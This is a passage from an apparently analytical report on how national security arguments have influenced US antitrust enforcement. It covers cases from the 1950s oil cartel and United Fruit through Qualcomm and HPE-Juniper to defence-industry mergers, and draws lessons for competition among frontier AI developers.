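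The companies now had a strong bargaining position. They already had enough oil from other countries, and they said they would join the Iranian consortium only in the national interest and only with antitrust immunity for producing the oil. The Justice Department granted this immunity, although its authority was doubtful. To avoid contradicting itself, the department then removed production and refining from its lawsuit and kept only the allegations about distribution, marketing, pricing and transport.

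The government then made further concessions to the companies. In January 1956 the acting attorney general announced that he would withdraw approval from an agreement among the companies that dated from the Iranian crisis, because it did more harm than good. He let it stand under pressure from the Office of Defense Mobilization. The government and the companies also secretly agreed that its antitrust safeguards would cover only the gathering of information and would have no effect in an emergency. Later that year the Suez crisis threatened Europe's oil supply, and the companies obtained immunity again.

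The judge also deferred to the State Department over documents from the companies' foreign subsidiaries. When the Justice Department asked for them, he sought the State Department's view. The reply was noncommittal but favourable to the companies, so he refused the request. He ordered the companies to produce the documents only after the State Department approved.

The Justice Department eventually settled with Exxon, Gulf and Texaco. It was unwilling to take Mobil and Chevron to trial, and in 1968 it dropped the suit against them. A series of concessions, rather than any single decision, had undermined the case. Most had a plausible reason at the time, since Europe needed oil, but each made the next harder to refuse, because the government kept authorising the kind of cooperation it was suing to stop.

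### United Fruit

By the mid-1950s the United Fruit Company had almost 65% of the American banana market and owned large plantations in Guatemala. The Justice Department had finished a preliminary investigation and found ample grounds for a monopoly case. But Guatemala's left-wing government, under Jacobo Árbenz, had begun to seize the company's land, eventually taking 400,000 acres. Many American officials saw communism behind the seizures.

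United Fruit lobbied the State Department about the government's planned antitrust suit against it. In February 1953 dozens of members of Congress sent the department telegrams supporting the company. On 6 May company officials met John Moors Cabot, an assistant secretary of state who regarded communism as an international conspiracy. They steered the conversation away from the company's unpopularity in Latin America and towards the suit. Samuel Baggett, a vice president of the company, argued that if the American government sued, everyone would assume the company had done something seriously wrong. Eisenhower and his Secretary of State then intervened to postpone the suit.

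After a coup with American backing overthrew Árbenz in 1954, the State Department switched to favouring a lawsuit against United Fruit, which would help to show critics at home and in Central America that Washington did not serve the company. The Justice Department sued. The State Department soon changed its mind again, because a senior official feared that the case would discourage American investment in Guatemala, and it asked for a quick settlement that dealt only with the company's worst behaviour. The antitrust lawyers refused, telling the diplomats that companies too often escaped by setting one part of the government against another. The State Department's legal counsel agreed and promised to stay out, but the case still ended in a modest consent decree, close to what the department had wanted.

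In O'Keefe's study, the government used antitrust law to serve an unrelated foreign policy aim only against United Fruit, and even that investigation began for economic reasons. O'Keefe looked for such cases because companies might fear them. For example, a government could threaten an AI developer with an antitrust suit to press it to give up a stated objection to military work. In the episodes O'Keefe found, officials were much more likely to use security as a reason for leniency.

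### The Bell System and Laker Airways

The Justice Department sued in November 1974 to break up the Bell System, AT&T's national telephone network. The case was still in court when Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. His Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AT&T's network was the most important one serving the country's strategic weapons. He said he had written to the attorney general to urge very strongly that the Justice Department dismiss the suit.

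Weinberger's argument was at least as good as the one for United Fruit. The armed forces did use the network, and he believed they needed it in one piece. William Baxter, who led the Antitrust Division, continued the case anyway, and Reagan, who had a reputation as a hawk, sided with him. The clearest difference between Baxter and Arnold is that Baxter's president supported him. Determination cannot fully explain why Baxter's case survived, because Arnold had been just as determined. It may also have helped that the case had been in court for more than six years, since ending a public lawsuit attracts more attention than closing an investigation.

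Reagan decided the other way in the case of Laker Airways, a British airline that had sold cheap tickets between London and New York from 1977 until it collapsed in 1982. Its liquidators sued British and American airlines, alleging that they had coordinated low fares to ruin Laker, and the Antitrust Division began a grand jury investigation. The British government was preparing to privatise British Airways, one of the accused companies. It objected strongly and refused to approve new discount fares that American airlines had proposed. In November 1984 Reagan told the Justice Department to halt the investigation. The liquidators' lawsuit continued, because a president cannot dismiss a private lawsuit.

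### What O'Keefe's eleven cases can show

O'Keefe searched legal and historical writing, and to a lesser extent court decisions, for every American case with a substantial discussion of how national security had influenced antitrust enforcement. His table lists eleven cases, though his text once says twelve. For each case, he recorded whether the conduct that concerned security officials was the same conduct that broke antitrust law, whether the government sued or held back, whether he could find evidence that the president took part, whether security and economic considerations favored different outcomes, and, if they did, which prevailed.

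| Case | O'Keefe's date | President took part | Which prevailed in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| German sabotage in the First World War | 1916 | No | No conflict |
| Military optical instruments | 1940 | No | No conflict |
| Synthetic rubber | 1942 | Yes | No conflict |
| Union Pacific Railroad | 1943 | Yes | Security |
| Oil cartel | 1952 | Yes | Security, generally |
| United Fruit | 1953 | Yes | Security, generally |
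| Uranium cartel | 1972 | No (speculative) | Security (speculative) |
| Bell System | 1974 | Yes | Economics |
| Laker Airways | 1984 | Yes | Security |
| Defence industry mergers | 1985–99 | No | Generally no conflict |
| Pentagon proposal to review mergers | 2015 | No | Economics |

Security and economics conflicted in seven cases, and a president took part in five of them. Security prevailed in all four conflicts that O'Keefe dates from 1940 to 1972, but economics prevailed in two of the three since. He concluded that economic concerns had come to matter more over time, and suggested two possible reasons. From the late 1970s, the Chicago school of economics persuaded courts and officials that antitrust law should protect efficient markets and little else. The end of the Cold War may also have made security seem less urgent, in which case the trend could reverse if a similar rivalry returned.

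Seven cases are weak evidence of a trend. If the two economic victories had fallen at random among the seven, both would be among the last three cases in 3 of the 21 possible arrangements, or one time in seven. The true chance of a coincidence is probably higher, because O'Keefe chose the dividing line after he had seen the results.

One of the two economic victories is also weak evidence on whether security arguments shield companies, because in 2015 the Pentagon wanted power to block more mergers of its suppliers and the antitrust agencies successfully defended their own, more lenient approach. Excluding that case leaves six conflicts in which a security or diplomatic argument favoured leniency. The outcome was lenient in five of them, all except the Bell System case.

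The end of the Cold War cannot explain that exception either, because Reagan sided with Baxter before it ended. The Pentagon's proposal is the only conflict in the table that came after the Cold War. The Chicago school's influence fits the dates better, but Reagan still halted the Laker investigation a few years later. The two decisions may have differed simply because Britain, unlike Weinberger, could retaliate.

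Some of O'Keefe's coding is also open to dispute. He counts foreign policy as national security, so a dispute over air fares counts as much as the supply of munitions. In the uranium case, the Justice Department charged only Gulf Oil and none of the international cartel's foreign members. Gulf paid a $40,000 fine for joining the cartel. Two writers on the industry suspected that the Australian and Canadian governments had influenced the outcome through the State Department. The Justice Department denied taking orders, and O'Keefe marks his entry for the case as speculative.

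The sample probably understates how often security arguments succeed. O'Keefe, who notes that he is not a historian, could find only disputes that someone had written about, and he expected that some evidence had never become public. Investigations that officials close quietly, or never open, leave little to find. His table also lists the wartime moratorium only once, under Union Pacific, although the Secretaries of War and the Navy stopped more than 20 cases. If each of those cases had its own row, security arguments would have succeeded in nearly every conflict on the list.

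The evidence that the president mattered is stronger than the evidence for the trend, because the detailed histories support it independently. Roosevelt, Truman, Eisenhower and Reagan each settled a dispute that their departments could not. These presidents controlled the Justice Department, but the FTC was independent, and its staff produced the study of the oil cartel that Truman's security advisers had wanted to hide. The president has controlled both agencies since the Supreme Court's decision of June 2026, so a company seeking antitrust relief on security grounds now has fewer officials to persuade.

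These cases leave out much that matters for AI safety, because nearly all of them were about prices and supply. None concerned whether a product was dangerous. Even the uranium case was about the price of fuel, not the safety of reactors. Delay is more tolerable in such cases because a company that fixes prices can pay a fine or compensation years later. That is why the men who designed the wartime procedure could promise that a postponed case was not a pardon. If a developer releases a dangerous AI model, a prosecution five years later might come too late to repair the damage.

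However, antitrust lawyers would rarely be able to stop such a release. Their cases affect safety mainly by changing how many independent developers there are. The historian Burton Kaufman, whom O'Keefe relies on for the oil case, concluded that American policy had maintained the big companies' hold on Middle Eastern oil without getting significant changes in return. A similar series of concessions to AI developers could leave customers and regulators dependent on the same few companies, even if each concession had a good reason at the time.

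## What courts and competition agencies accept as a security argument today

An American company that has restrained competition cannot defend itself in court by showing that the restraint protects people. The Supreme Court settled this in 1978, in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States. The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, and the Justice Department sued to end the ban. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs that would hurt people.

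The justices declined to consider whether the society's public safety argument was true. They held that under the rule of reason a judge considers only whether a restraint helps or harms competition, and a defendant may not argue that competition itself is dangerous. In their view, Congress had already decided when it passed the Sherman Act that competition improves safety and durability as well as price, and anyone who wanted an exception for a particular industry should ask Congress. The same reasoning excludes national security arguments, and it is one reason AI developers worry about agreeing on common precautions. The Court had taken a similar view of mergers in a 1963 case about two Philadelphia banks, holding that wider social or economic benefits cannot justify a merger that may substantially lessen competition.

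This rule binds judges, so it matters only if someone sues and the case does not settle. Officials have much more freedom in deciding whether to sue. McLaughlin (2024), in *National Security and Competition*, notes that between 1979 and 1994 the federal antitrust agencies approved more than 300 defence industry mergers and litigated four.

Security can also matter when a judge decides whether to issue an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The judge must usually weigh the public interest, which includes national defence. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court lifted whale-protection limits that lower courts had placed on the Navy's sonar training.

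Judges have mostly been sceptical of security arguments for mergers. One blocked a merger in 1989 despite finding that it could serve the national defence. Another blocked a merger of ammunition makers in 1992 because security concerns did not outweigh the public interest in competition. In a 1981 case, the security argument favoured an injunction against the merger, since weaker competition might have affected the quality and price of the Navy's weapons. McLaughlin, an antitrust lawyer, concludes that real conflicts between competition and security are rare, because a merger's effects on price, output and quality usually determine whether it helps the armed forces. He advises companies to present security claims as claims about competition, unless the danger is glaringly obvious, such as losing control of a critical technology.

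That conclusion fits weapons makers better than frontier AI developers. When the government is the main customer, harm to competition is often also harm to security. But most customers of AI developers are private businesses and individuals, and losing a lead over China might not affect the prices they pay.

### Qualcomm

Qualcomm makes modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns patents that companies need to meet the industry's technical standards. In January 2017 the FTC accused it of using the patents to protect its chip business. Qualcomm refused to license them to rival chipmakers, and it sold chips only to phone makers that had also bought a patent licence, a policy known as "no license, no chips". It also charged royalties on every phone, even one containing a rival's chip, which the FTC said amounted to a surcharge on the rivals' products.

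After a ten-day trial, Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC on 21 May 2019. Her worldwide injunction required Qualcomm to license its patents to rival chipmakers, to stop making chip sales conditional on a patent licence, and to renegotiate its contracts with phone makers.

The Justice Department took the other side. On 2 May it had asked Koh to hold a separate hearing on remedies if she found a violation, but she had not held one. On 16 July it urged the appeals court to suspend the injunction while Qualcomm appealed. Most of this filing, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019), is ordinary antitrust argument. The department said that high prices are not illegal in themselves, that companies generally have no duty to deal with their rivals, and that the injunction covered markets the trial had not examined.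 But it began the filing by describing Qualcomm's importance to the armed forces and to 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and ended by arguing that even a risk to national security was reason enough not to enforce the remedy immediately.

Ellen Lord, who was in charge of acquisition at the Defense Department, and Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer, supplied sworn declarations. According to the declarations and the filing, the injunction would cut Qualcomm's royalties, so Qualcomm would spend less on research and lose influence in the international bodies that set 5G standards. Chinese companies such as Huawei would gain influence in its place, which might expose American communications to espionage. Lord added that Qualcomm held classified contracts and that nobody could fill its role in 5G in the short term.

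Each step is plausible, and the government had used the same reasoning the year before to block a hostile takeover of Qualcomm, partly because a new owner might cut research. But Lord did not estimate how much revenue Qualcomm would lose or how much research that revenue paid for. She also objected only to measures that "inappropriately" limited the company, which left the judges to decide whether this injunction did.

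The FTC opposed the suspension, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit granted it on 23 August 2019. Its order, *FTC v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2019), applies the usual test for suspending a judgment. The judges found serious questions about whether Koh was right on the law. They also found that Qualcomm could not easily undo new contracts if it later won. On the public interest, they called the case unique because the government was divided. They noted that the Defense and Energy Departments saw a threat to security, but did not decide whether the threat was real.

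The Justice Department later went further, arguing that the appeals court should set aside the remedy because Koh had failed to consider national security. The FTC replied that such arguments have no place in modern antitrust analysis. It said that if Qualcomm's profits served the national interest, the government should find a way to support them other than allowing illegal conduct.

On 11 August 2020 the appeals court ruled for Qualcomm without relying on either side's view of security. According to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Ninth Circuit Holds That Qualcomms Patent Licensing Program Does Not Violate US*, the court held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its patents to rival chipmakers, that its royalties were not anticompetitive, and that its "no license, no chips" policy did not undermine competition in the relevant markets. Skadden's *Ninth Circuit Strikes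 Down Sweeping Injunction Against Qualcomm* (2020) adds that Judge Koh had wrongly looked for harm outside those markets and had relied on agreements that ended before the FTC sued.

The security argument therefore helped Qualcomm delay the remedy for almost a year, but Qualcomm won the case on ordinary antitrust grounds. The judges did not have to decide whether security concerns could justify weakening the remedy for a proven violation, a question that would matter to an AI developer that had lost an antitrust case.

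The two agencies could argue in open court because the FTC was independent of the president. Now that he can dismiss its commissioners at will, an objection from the Defense Department might persuade the FTC to drop a similar case, and then no judge would read the declarations.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies sell wireless networks to large organisations, and ranked second and third in the American market, behind Cisco. The Justice Department sued to block the merger in January 2025 and settled in June, less than two weeks before trial.

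A group of states, suspecting that lobbyists had arranged the settlement, persuaded the court to let them investigate. Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from the documents and testimony the states obtained. Judge P. Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this evidence in his *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). The Justice Department and HPE did not meaningfully contest the states' account.

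The merger looked unlawful on the usual measures. The government's expert calculated that it would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 343 points to 3,874, far above the level at which the agencies presume harm. HPE's expert put the increase at 331 points. But the combined company's share would have been about 27%, just under the 30% that courts have treated as a warning sign since the Philadelphia bank case.

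HPE hired three well-connected advisers in January 2025. One of them, Arthur Schwartz, focused on the security agencies. On 21 May he and John Schultz, HPE's chief operating and legal officer, met CIA deputy director Michael Ellis and the Pentagon's head of policy, Elbridge Colby. Schwartz later spoke to CIA director John Ratcliffe. HPE executives also spoke to the National Security Agency's chief information officer, and other HPE staff contacted people connected to the National Security Council.

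Meanwhile the Antitrust Division's lawyers were rejecting HPE's offers to license some of Juniper's source code to a competitor. They wanted HPE to sell Juniper's wireless business. At a meeting on 5 June, Gail Slater, the division's head, rejected HPE's claim that mergers creating national champions would make the country more secure. Her deputy, Roger Alford, said "No more lobbyists" to each person there as he shook their hand.

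HPE then appealed to the department's senior leaders. It told the court it did so partly because it feared the division "was not taking the national security benefits of the transaction seriously". On 18 June Schultz discussed national security, among other things, with Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff. Mizelle passed the negotiations to another senior official, Stanley Woodward, who agreed to terms within days. The division's staff kept preparing for trial until at least 25 June.

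Under the settlement, HPE kept Juniper's wireless business but had to license the source code and sell its own Instant On line, which is aimed mainly at smaller businesses and had about 0.1% of the market. In July the department fired Alford and a colleague, William Rinner, for "insubordination". Alford testified that he had learned they were really fired for objecting to the settlement.

The court papers establish that HPE lobbied the security agencies, but they contain less about how the agencies responded. Pitts cited a newspaper for the claim that the CIA's director and other intelligence officials expressed support for HPE. One public comment on the settlement cited an Axios report that the intelligence community had pressed the department to settle.

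The security argument is also hard to separate from other explanations. Some of the division's staff may have recommended against suing in 2024, and a trial would have been risky. The lobbyists had personal ties to senior officials, and Alford believed political connections were deciding cases. At a hearing in March 2026, a government lawyer dismissed the states' inquiry as "a political diversion", according to the court's transcript (2026). The security argument probably helped HPE, at least by giving it a respectable reason to ask senior officials to overrule the staff.

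The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a judge to decide whether a settlement like this one serves the public interest. Congress passed it after a scandal over the Nixon administration's antitrust settlement with the conglomerate ITT. The act also requires companies to disclose their contacts with federal officials about a settlement. HPE did not disclose its meetings with the CIA, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, claiming they were not about the settlement. Pitts ruled that HPE should have disclosed the meetings, and that the government should have disclosed the alternative remedies it had considered.

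He nevertheless approved the settlement on 12 August 2026. He accepted that blocking the merger would have been better for competition, but he had no power to order it, because the government could drop its case if he refused the settlement. He therefore considered weak conditions better than none. He did not rely on the security benefits that HPE had described to officials, so nobody has tested them in court. The American Economic Liberties Project, one of the groups that had objected to the settlement, argued that losing a supplier would make the country's technology less secure by leaving it dependent on fewer companies.

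The Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts are asking whether the Tunney Act still has any practical effect. The Act exposed the lobbying, but only because the states intervened. The states may still bring their own case against the HPE-Juniper merger.

HPE, like United Fruit in the 1950s, lobbied security or foreign policy officials outside the Justice Department. In both cases, the government settled for less than its antitrust lawyers had wanted. A frontier AI developer that sells to the same agencies could do this more easily because it would already know the officials.

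### When security facts count as competition facts

Some security arguments are legitimate even under the strict rule. *National security considerations in competition enforcement*, a 2026 background note by the OECD secretariat, proposes a way to identify them. The note is meant for discussion and does not give the official view of the OECD's members, which are mostly rich countries.

Under the OECD's test, a security concern counts if it changes something that a competition authority would have to assess anyway. For example, a security rule may stop a company from selling to certain customers, so it does not compete for them, or a merger may leave an industry dependent on one supplier. Claims about geopolitical strength that nobody can express as an effect on a market belong in procurement, subsidies or foreign investment screening. Companies cannot cite security to excuse price fixing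 or bid rigging.

Security concerns about foreign suppliers can count against a merger, as they did in 2019 when the European Commission blocked the merger of Siemens and Alstom, the German and French train makers. The companies argued that they needed to combine because they faced large Chinese competitors. The Commission concluded that, in railway signalling, those competitors would not become credible bidders in Europe within five years. They had no European contracts and little contact with customers, and some railway managers had security concerns about giving major contracts to a Chinese company. The Commission therefore found that the Chinese suppliers would put little competitive pressure on the merged company.

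An American AI developer could face the same difficulty. If Congress barred Chinese models from federal contract work, as the two House committee chairs proposed in November 2026, officials reviewing a merger between two American developers would have a reason to leave those models out of at least part of the market. That would make the market look more concentrated. The merging companies could still argue that they need to be large to compete abroad, but they would have to show that their American customers would benefit.

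Security restrictions can also show which companies compete with each other. In the FTC's monopoly case against Meta, the court heard that people used Facebook and Instagram more after India banned TikTok in 2020 and when TikTok was briefly unavailable in the United States in January 2025. A similar restriction on a Chinese model would show which American models its users switched to.

In 2021, British authorities considered competition and national security separately when they reviewed the chipmaker Nvidia's proposed takeover of Arm. Arm designs the basic architecture of many of the world's chips and licenses it to companies that compete with Nvidia. Britain's competition authority feared that Nvidia would restrict or degrade their access. It did not need a security argument, because this kind of harm to rivals was already a familiar competition concern. The government ordered its own review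 on national security grounds. The FTC also challenged the takeover, and Nvidia abandoned it.

The OECD applies the same reasoning to AI. It says the geopolitical importance of AI is not itself a competition question, and that authorities should ask whether partnerships between cloud providers and model developers make the developers less independent or help competitors exchange information. This question covers one threat to scrutiny by rivals, which is that some developers depend on their competitors for chips. Under this framework, an authority can also count the loss of a competitor that tested its products more carefully, if customers value the testing, but it cannot easily count dangers to people who never bought the product.

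The framework's main weakness is that it only guides people who want to follow it. The OECD would send a claim like HPE's, about national champions, to another part of government. HPE did take its security arguments to the CIA and the Pentagon, but it also took them to the officials in charge of the antitrust case.

### Objections to remedies

Security arguments are likely to be most effective after a company has lost its case and the judge is choosing a remedy. At that stage the judge has to predict what an order will do, and the parties can argue about the public interest. Three remedies that a court might impose on an AI developer would each attract a different objection.

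A developer facing a break-up would probably say that dividing its researchers, chips or cloud business would delay work that the armed forces depend on. Defence officials made a similar prediction about breaking up AT&T's telephone network, and a task force representing several cabinet departments recommended dropping the case. According to the OECD, later evidence indicates that the break-up did not weaken the network's resilience or national security, and that it brought new competitors into long-distance, mobile and data services. That error is a good reason to ask for evidence when a developer makes a similar prediction, although it does not show that the new prediction is wrong.

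Finding a buyer could be a more serious problem. When the European Commission required the Italian energy company ENI to sell its shares in several gas pipelines, the Italian government stressed that one of them was important to national security. Some of the assets went to a state-controlled buyer whose links to ENI later raised doubts about its independence. An American court that ordered the sale of a frontier AI laboratory would probably have to exclude many foreign buyers. Few domestic companies could afford one, and most that could are already large technology companies, so the sale might only shift the concentration to one of them.

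An order to share data or models would raise the fear that the material would reach a foreign rival. This fear is reasonable, because Chinese developers have already used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. A court can partly address it by choosing who may receive the material and requiring security audits. The court has less control over model weights, because it cannot recall a stolen copy. The permanence of such a theft would also help a developer that asked to delay the order during its appeal, since the Qualcomm judges gave weight to harm that Qualcomm could not undo.

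Interoperability lets other companies' products work with a dominant company's own. Dominant companies often object that this gives attackers more ways in. The OECD considers the objection plausible in some cases and suggests asking what precise risk a restriction addresses, how it reduces that risk, and whether it is broader than necessary. If a developer closed its interface to a rival's product but left it open to equally risky partners, it would have trouble answering the last question.

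In March 2025, while the Justice Department was asking a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, a Google spokesperson said the proposed remedies would harm the American economy and national security. The department's proposal would have addressed part of this concern by denying Google's search data to any competitor that posed a risk to national security. When the judge refused to order the sale that September, he gave competition reasons, chiefly that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints.

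### Has the trend towards economics held?

O'Keefe wrote in 2020 that economic concerns had gradually come to outweigh security in antitrust decisions. Going by the reasons judges give, he still seems to be right. The final rulings on Qualcomm, HPE and Chrome all rest on competition, as does the OECD's framework.

But O'Keefe counted outcomes, and these are less favourable to his view. In the three conflicts he dated after 1972, economics prevailed twice and security once. HPE got its merger after lobbying the security agencies, and counting that as a success for security would make the tally two each. Qualcomm also got the result the Defense Department wanted, and adding it would put security ahead by three to two. Both additions are debatable, since Qualcomm won on other grounds and HPE may have won through its connections. Even so, they show that the original trend rested on very few cases.

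Specialist opinion is also shifting. The business group BIAC's *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026) describes a growing trend towards considering wider social aims in merger control. The *Antitrust Chronicle*'s *(Geo)Political Antitrust* (2026) says the assumptions behind antitrust as a technical discipline look increasingly unsettled.

So far, the change has been among officials rather than judges. Judges must explain how much weight they give a security argument, and the other side can answer it, but an official who hears the same argument in private can act on it without explanation. The HPE case suggests that a court may learn of this only when it is too late to stop the merger.

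## Mergers in the American defence industry and their effects on the government as buyer

HPE had to persuade security officials that its merger would help the country, but in 1993 the Pentagon already favoured mergers among its weapons makers. It told the companies that there were too many of them and helped pay for the mergers that followed. Economists have since measured some of the effects on the government as a buyer.

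### The Last Supper

By 1993 the defence budget had been falling for years, and spending on new equipment was falling fastest. The Defense Science Board's *Antitrust Aspects of Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994) put the expected drop in procurement at 68% between 1985 and 1995, after inflation. Companies that had built factories for the military build-up of the 1980s had far too much capacity. The government paid for much of it, because many contracts covered a company's costs, including its overheads. A factory that costs $100 million a year to keep open adds $1 million to the cost of each aircraft if it makes 100 a year, but $4 million if it makes only 25.

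That year Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest defence companies to dinner. Perry showed them a graph of how many companies the budget could no longer support and encouraged them to combine. Norm Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, later called the dinner the Last Supper. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998), a Pentagon study had concluded that the country needed two makers of fighter aircraft, not five, and one maker of bombers, not three. Aspin and Perry refused to choose the survivors and left that to the market.

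The Pentagon agreed to reimburse some of the cost of restructuring after a merger. By March 1997 it had let contractors claim more than $700 million, expecting to save nearly $4 billion. Many workers lost their jobs, and critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs". Augustine, whose company had by then merged with Lockheed, said in 1996 that ten strong competitors would be better than two, but that the real choice was between ten weak ones and two strong ones. He said the merger was saving $1.8 billion a year, most of which would go to the government.

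The 1993 "Last Supper" dinner probably gets too much credit or blame for the mergers. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, argues that the industry would have consolidated anyway. She cites an estimate that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987. A Pentagon official had already told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. One statistical study found that defence mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed defence spending. But Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, accepts that official encouragement may have sped up the mergers and helped some escape antitrust challenges they deserved.

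### Why antitrust review survived

The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, how it should take part in the antitrust agencies' reviews of these mergers, rather than asking Congress to exempt them from antitrust law. Robert Pitofsky, an antitrust scholar who became chairman of the FTC a year later, led the board's task force. Its members unanimously recommended against an exemption. They proposed that the FTC and the Justice Department keep the final decision and that the Pentagon tell them what only it knew, such as whether two sonar systems could do the same job or which companies could bid for a future aircraft.

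The task force expected the agencies to give great weight to a security argument if the Pentagon supported it with specific facts. But it reserved the term "national security" for mergers that would preserve something vital to the country's defence, such as a particular factory or design team. It expected few such cases because it thought, as McLaughlin later did, that most security claims were really about the price or quality of weapons.

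The government benefited from keeping the merger rules in 1989, when a judge blocked Imo Industries from buying Optic-Electronic Corporation, its closest competitor in making a tube for night-vision devices. The Pentagon was about to award its last big contract for that tube. Because of the injunction, the two companies had to bid against each other, which saved the government an estimated $23 million. The FTC then let them merge, so the government also got any benefit the merger had to offer.

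The agencies followed the task force's approach. The Federal Trade Commission (1997) said it judged defence mergers under the same guidelines as any others, and cited the task force in support. A later task force of the Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon had adopted many of the 1994 proposals. The industry still shrank under these rules, because the agencies allowed nearly all the large mergers.

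### How few suppliers remain

According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which contract directly with the military for whole weapon systems, fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s. This count is inexact. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the same two numbers in 1998, but it started counting from 1984 and its five companies included Litton instead of General Dynamics. The Pentagon also buys from other companies, and the top five received 31% of its contract spending in 2000, up from 22% in 1990.

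The Pentagon's supplier counts for each type of weapon are more useful. The last two columns below show the Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated from these counts, assuming that all suppliers of a weapon have equal shares.

| Weapon type | Suppliers, 1990 | Suppliers, 1998 | Suppliers, 2020 | Index, 1990 | Index, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 | 769 | 3,333 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1,250 | 3,333 |
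| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1,667 | 5,000 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1,667 | 3,333 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2,500 | 3,333 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3,333 | 5,000 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3,333 | 5,000 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3,333 | 10,000 |

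If suppliers have equal shares, the index for tactical missiles is 10,000 ÷ 13, or about 769, with 13 suppliers and 10,000 ÷ 3, or about 3,333, with three. Under the merger guidelines of the time, a market was unconcentrated below 1,000 and highly concentrated above 1,800. Assuming equal shares, six of the ten types were below 1,800 in 1990, and none was by 2020. Unequal shares would make the index higher.

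Those guidelines themselves suggested assigning companies equal shares in markets where they bid for contracts, because past sales are a poor guide to who will win the next one. The Defense Science Board warned that this method can hide large differences in cost and skill. Some of the Pentagon's counts are also doubtful. Its list of satellite makers still includes Hughes, whose satellite business Boeing bought in 2000. Its list of launch suppliers includes Boeing and Lockheed Martin separately, although they combined their rocket businesses in 2006, and it omits SpaceX, perhaps because its rockets are partly reusable.

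### Effects on contracts and costs

A merger leaves fewer suppliers, but prices may not rise if the merged company has lower costs. Carril and Duggan (2020) tested the effects of mergers in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, using 4.3 million records of Pentagon contracts from 1985 to 2001. They sorted the purchases into 97 markets and studied four large mergers: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with Hughes Aircraft and part of Texas Instruments.

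Simply comparing concentrated and unconcentrated markets would mislead, because a company might dominate a market by inventing something better, and the government might stop asking for other bids for the same reason. Carril and Duggan therefore used only the rise in concentration that each merger should have caused, given the companies' earlier market shares. Lockheed had 21.62% of the market for guided missiles and Martin Marietta had 4.86%, so their merger should have added 2 × 21.62 × 4.86, or about 210 points, to the concentration index. In the market for weapons such as guns, Martin Marietta had 20.68% but Lockheed had only 0.02%, so the same merger should have added about one point. If contracts then changed more in the missile market than in the gun market, the merger was a likely cause.

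The mergers reduced competition for contracts. A merger between two companies that each have 10% of a market adds 200 points to the concentration index. Carril and Duggan estimated that such a merger would raise the share of money that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after receiving a single bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. They estimated that it would also raise the share of money in cost-plus contracts by about 5 points, from an average of 15%. Under a cost-plus contract the government pays whatever the work costs plus a fee, so it bears the risk of overruns, which the company bears under a fixed-price contract.

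To test whether the mergers had caused these changes, Carril and Duggan looked at the planned 1998 merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the government blocked. If companies merely tended to merge where competition was already declining, it should also have declined in the markets these two shared, but it did not. Carril and Duggan also made up random mergers and measured their apparent effects. Only 4% of these produced a result as strong as the real one for competition, and about 8% did for contract type, so the second finding is less certain.

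The researchers found no clear rise in costs. Spending fell slightly in the markets most affected by the mergers, relative to other markets, though spending depends on how much the Pentagon buys as well as on prices. The Pentagon also changed and cancelled contracts less often in those markets. The researchers then compared 118 large weapons programmes run by companies that merged with 76 run by companies that did not. Costs rose by 1% to 2% more in the programmes whose companies merged, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 12%, so the study shows that costs did not soar but cannot rule out a rise that would be very expensive for a large weapons programme.

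Other reviews have reached similar conclusions about price. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, found the industry more concentrated than at any time in 50 years but saw little evidence of harm so far, partly because many of the mergers were recent. The Pentagon's 2022 report says studies have found no strong link between consolidation and programme prices. It identifies scarce supplies, weaker incentives to innovate and fragile supply chains as greater concerns.

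Some officials also blame consolidation for slow production. While the United States was sending weapons to Ukraine, a Pentagon official said that dependence on fewer contractors limited everyone's ability to increase output, according to Thropp (2023). Mullins disagrees and blames decades of contracts that rewarded low costs and never paid companies to keep spare capacity. Her explanation fits what Jacques Gansler, who was then in charge of buying weapons, said in 1998, that the country no longer needed to be able to expand production of ships, tanks or aircraft quickly in a war.

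### When the Pentagon wanted more competition

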